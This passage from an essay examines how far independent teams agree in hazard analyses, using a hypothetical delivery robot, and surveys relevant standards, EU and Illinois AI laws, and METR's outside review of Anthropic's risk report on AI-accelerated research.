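Some developers of advanced AI now make similar arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's own models, states completeness as a separate claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient". Its other claims cover how likely particular harms are and whether safeguards would prevent them. This is better than leaving completeness unstated, because a reviewer can reject that claim and still accept the evidence about a safeguard.

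### Two views of an analysis that others can't reproduce

Critics can argue that unreproducible results cannot justify priorities. Suppose the company fits a lamp because one failure scored 256, but does nothing about another because it scored 192. Anyone the second failure injures deserves a reason based on the robot, and the team's score of 192 is a poor reason if an equally competent team would have scored it 256.

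Low agreement also lets a company choose a favourable result. In one round of the driverless-pod workshop, one group in three rated a collision so low that ISO 26262 would have added no requirements. If one competent team in three would do the same for the robot, a company that commissions three separate analyses has a 70% chance of getting at least one such rating. It could submit only that analysis, and the regulator would have no way to know about the other two.

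The opposing view is that hazard analysis is a disciplined search whose value lies in the hazards it finds. Schmidt and Herbig take roughly this position on HAZOP. If one analyst suspects that the detector misses wheelchair users, they can have it tested, and the result doesn't depend on how many colleagues suspected the same thing. On this view, low agreement is a reason to search again, since it suggests that there are more hazards to find.

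Each view has a weakness. A company that throws out the scores must still set priorities, and it will probably do so by habit or by deferring to the most senior person in the room. Scores can also be good enough for obvious cases. The search view gives no reason to stop searching, but a company that puts a robot on the pavement has decided to stop.

Much of the dispute disappears when we ask what the company is using the analysis to prove.

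| Claim in the robot's safety case | Does it depend on analysts agreeing? | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The detector often misses wheelchair users | No | A test that others can repeat |
| The brakes stop the robot within a metre | No | Measurements on wet and dry pavements |
| The team followed the method | No | Complete worksheets |
| Worn brakes deserve money before video delays do | Yes | The same order from separate teams, or data on both failures |
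| Video delays are too minor to need a mitigation | Yes | Low scores from separate teams, or data |
| The list includes every serious hazard | Yes, but agreement is not enough | Separate searches, incident records and tests that look beyond the list |

One analyst can establish that a hazard exists if someone can check the finding. A claim that nothing else is wrong, or that a hazard is too small to matter, is much harder to check directly, so it rests on the expectation that other competent people would reach the same conclusion. The critics are therefore right about priorities and completeness, though the defenders are right about individual findings.

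### What the robot company could do

The most direct response to low agreement is a second, blind analysis. The company gives a second team the design documents and the intended use, but not the first team's diagram, list or scores. Both teams finish before either sees the other's work, and someone outside both teams matches the entries in their lists. For each serious hazard that only one team listed, the company then either runs a test or records its reason for rejecting the hazard.

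Even if a second team finds no new serious hazards, the first team's list may be incomplete. Suppose the second team lists 20 serious hazards, all of which the first team had already found. If the first team had missed 14% of the serious hazards, a random sample of 20 would still contain none of the missing ones about 5% of the time. So by the usual 95% standard, the company can't rule out that its list lacks one serious hazard in seven. If the second team lists 60 serious hazards and none are new, that limit falls to about 5%. These figures assume a random sample, but the second team's hazards aren't one, because both teams will tend to think of the easy ones.

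The company can reduce that problem by choosing people who know different things. A second team with a wheelchair user and someone who teaches blind people to get around a city would probably add more than another group of robot engineers. Pooling the two lists then gives the company more hazards to work on. If the teams disagree about the system's boundary, the company should record that as a difference in scope before anyone calculates how much the lists overlap.

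The company should also choose its matching rule before it sees the lists, and publish that rule. One sensible rule is to match two entries if the same mitigation would deal with both, so missed wheelchair users and pedestrians missed at night would remain separate hazards. A company could still pick a lenient rule to make its teams look consistent. If two teams list 12 and 10 hazards, a strict rule that finds four matches gives a Jaccard index of 22%, while a lenient rule that finds eight gives 57%. Publishing both figures and the paired entries would show readers how much the result depends on the rule.

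Recorded assumptions and dissent help later readers see when an analysis has gone out of date. MISRA recommends that organisations document the significant assumptions they make about each other's work. If a team records its assumption that one operator watches no more than four robots, and the sales department later doubles that number, somebody can find every mitigation that relied on the old limit. If three engineers score a frozen video feed as minor and the operator scores it as severe, the worksheet should keep the operator's score and her reason, because an average would hide both. But people can record only the assumptions they notice, and recording dissent has no effect unless somebody is required to respond to it.

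The company can then report scores as ranges and check whether each decision would change if it used another team's scores. Suppose it acts on every failure with a risk priority number of 200 or more, and two teams score the same three failures.

| Failure | Team A | Team B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector misses a wheelchair user | 8 × 5 × 7 = 280 | 9 × 4 × 8 = 288 | Act |
| Operator's video freezes | 6 × 6 × 5 = 180 | 7 × 6 × 6 = 252 | Disputed |
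| Robot scratches a parked car | 2 × 6 × 3 = 36 | 3 × 7 × 4 = 84 | Leave |

The teams' risk priority numbers differ for all three failures, but only the frozen video needs more work. The company could measure how often the video freezes, or install a better radio if that costs less than another meeting.

However, a range from two teams is too narrow. If three teams' scores come from the same spread of opinion, the third team's score is equally likely to be the lowest, the middle or the highest, so it has only a one-in-three chance of falling between the other two. A decision that is the same under two teams' scores might well change with a third. With five teams, a sixth team's score has a two-in-three chance of falling inside their range.

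Acting on the highest score anyone gives is safer for each failure, but it can leave a company with no priorities. Far more failures may then count as high-risk, as the Ontario physicists found with their "action priority" table.

**Monitoring for unlisted hazards** continues after the robots are in use. For each injury, near miss and emergency stop, staff check whether the cause was on the hazard list. If a third of the causes were not, the list was far from complete, regardless of how much the teams' findings overlapped.

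The detector's log is a poor source for this, because a detector that misses a pedestrian records an empty pavement. The company needs separate evidence, such as the operator's video or complaints from the public. To show with 95% confidence that unlisted hazards cause less than one serious injury per million hours, the fleet would need to run for about three million hours without such an injury. That would take 50 robots, each running ten hours a day, more than 16 years. Near misses are more useful because they happen more often. If they are 100 times as common, the company could show with the same confidence that unlisted hazards cause fewer than 100 near misses per million hours after about two months without one. Retraining the detector may create new hazards, so hours recorded before retraining are weaker evidence.

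### What standards and laws require

Current rules include parts of these responses, but none of the five discussed here appears to require two teams to analyse the same system separately and compare their results.

ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification published in 2024, extends ISO 26262 to cover AI in road vehicles. Under it, manufacturers analyse how errors in an AI component could lead to harm, then build an argument that the component is safe. ISO 26262 requires an independent review of the hazard analysis. The reviewer starts from a finished list of hazards, like the officials who reviewed the Hungarian food plant's HAZOP and still disagreed about its causes. The delivery robot is not a road vehicle, so its maker could borrow from these documents but would not have to follow them.

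UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, fits the robot better. It requires a safety case, provides long lists of prompts about things a designer might overlook, and calls for independent assessment. It also has companies track indicators that would show whether the safety case is failing in use, which is close to monitoring for unlisted hazards. The prompts should make different companies' analyses more alike, but an assessor who checks a safety case against the same prompts may miss whatever they leave out.

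*Article 9* of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to review and update their work regularly. They must also use data from monitoring after the sale to evaluate other risks. These reviews could catch a hazard that appears after retraining, but the same provider does them, so they would not show what another team would have found. "Reasonably foreseeable" is also hard to apply when competent teams foresee different things. If one hospital team lists a failure and the other doesn't, a court could take the first list as proof that people could foresee the failure, or the second as proof that many would not.

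Providers have some time before these duties apply. The main obligations start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those employers use in hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in products, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a law firm's summary of changes made in July 2026. One reason for the changes was that technical standards were late, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made them.

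The robot would probably count as machinery, which the same amendment removed from the products that must meet the full set of high-risk rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the Commission must instead write the corresponding requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) notes that these requirements must reflect the AI Act's duties on risk management and monitoring. Until they are published, the robot company can only guess at its future obligations from Article 9.

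In 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers of the most advanced models who sign it must assess four risks it names and look for others. The four are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Two signatories will always agree on these because the code supplies them, much as researchers supplied the causes in the Uber study. A test of agreement would have to compare the risks that signatories add, or the scenarios they write under each heading. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators in most cases, but they test the model rather than repeat the search for risks.

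Illinois is the first US state to require large frontier developers, those with advanced models and annual revenue above $500 million, to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 at the earliest. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

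The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it sets danger thresholds, applies mitigations and uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. An auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with that section of the law and assesses the developer's internal controls. A developer could pass this audit even if another competent team would dispute its risk assessment.

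The section allows an auditor to do more. The law gives auditors access to all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents, and bans payments that depend on the result. An auditor could use that access to have a second team assess the risks before it reads the developer's assessment. But the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, which would make it awkward to compare the two lists of risks in detail, and the public will see only a redacted report.

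### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In a recent voluntary outside review, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, examined the part of Anthropic's August 2026 report about AI that automates AI research. Much of the disagreement concerned a threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) lists its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up must plausibly come from AI doing that research.

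METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's public report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

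This resembles the failure that scores 192 when the company acts at 200. Neither side had missed a hazard that the other had found. Whether the speed-up was 1.9 or 2.1 made little difference to the conclusion that the risk was low, but it could determine whether the models had crossed the threshold. A public statement that the speed-up was "about two, and possibly above it" would have shown readers that the decision was close. Even in early November 2026, according to Cotra, Anthropic said in a securities filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

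METR reviewed Anthropic's private report and saw other internal data, so it knew the company's answer before forming its own. Knowing the answer in advance tends to produce agreement, so the parts METR accepted are weaker evidence than the same result from two separate assessments would have been. For the same reason, METR's disagreement is more informative than it would have been in a blind repeat.

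An outside reviewer can also accept a conclusion but find the case for it inadequate. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered an earlier report from February 2026, METR agreed that the risk was very low but did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. In a simple count of matching verdicts, this would be full agreement.

Access varies between reviews as well. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their review was lighter and based only on Anthropic's internal version. They could judge whether the argument was coherent, but could not check whether Anthropic had left out evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but did neither.

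METR had much better access for the research-automation review, but its readers did not. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion report, explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain how to combine it. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, read the published version as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

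In a blind repeat, METR would have received the raw data without Anthropic's estimate, and both organisations would have written down a range before comparing results. If a third group had worked from the same data, readers could also have learned how much of the gap came from the evidence and how much from the people interpreting it. The redactions prevent outside groups from doing this with the published reports.
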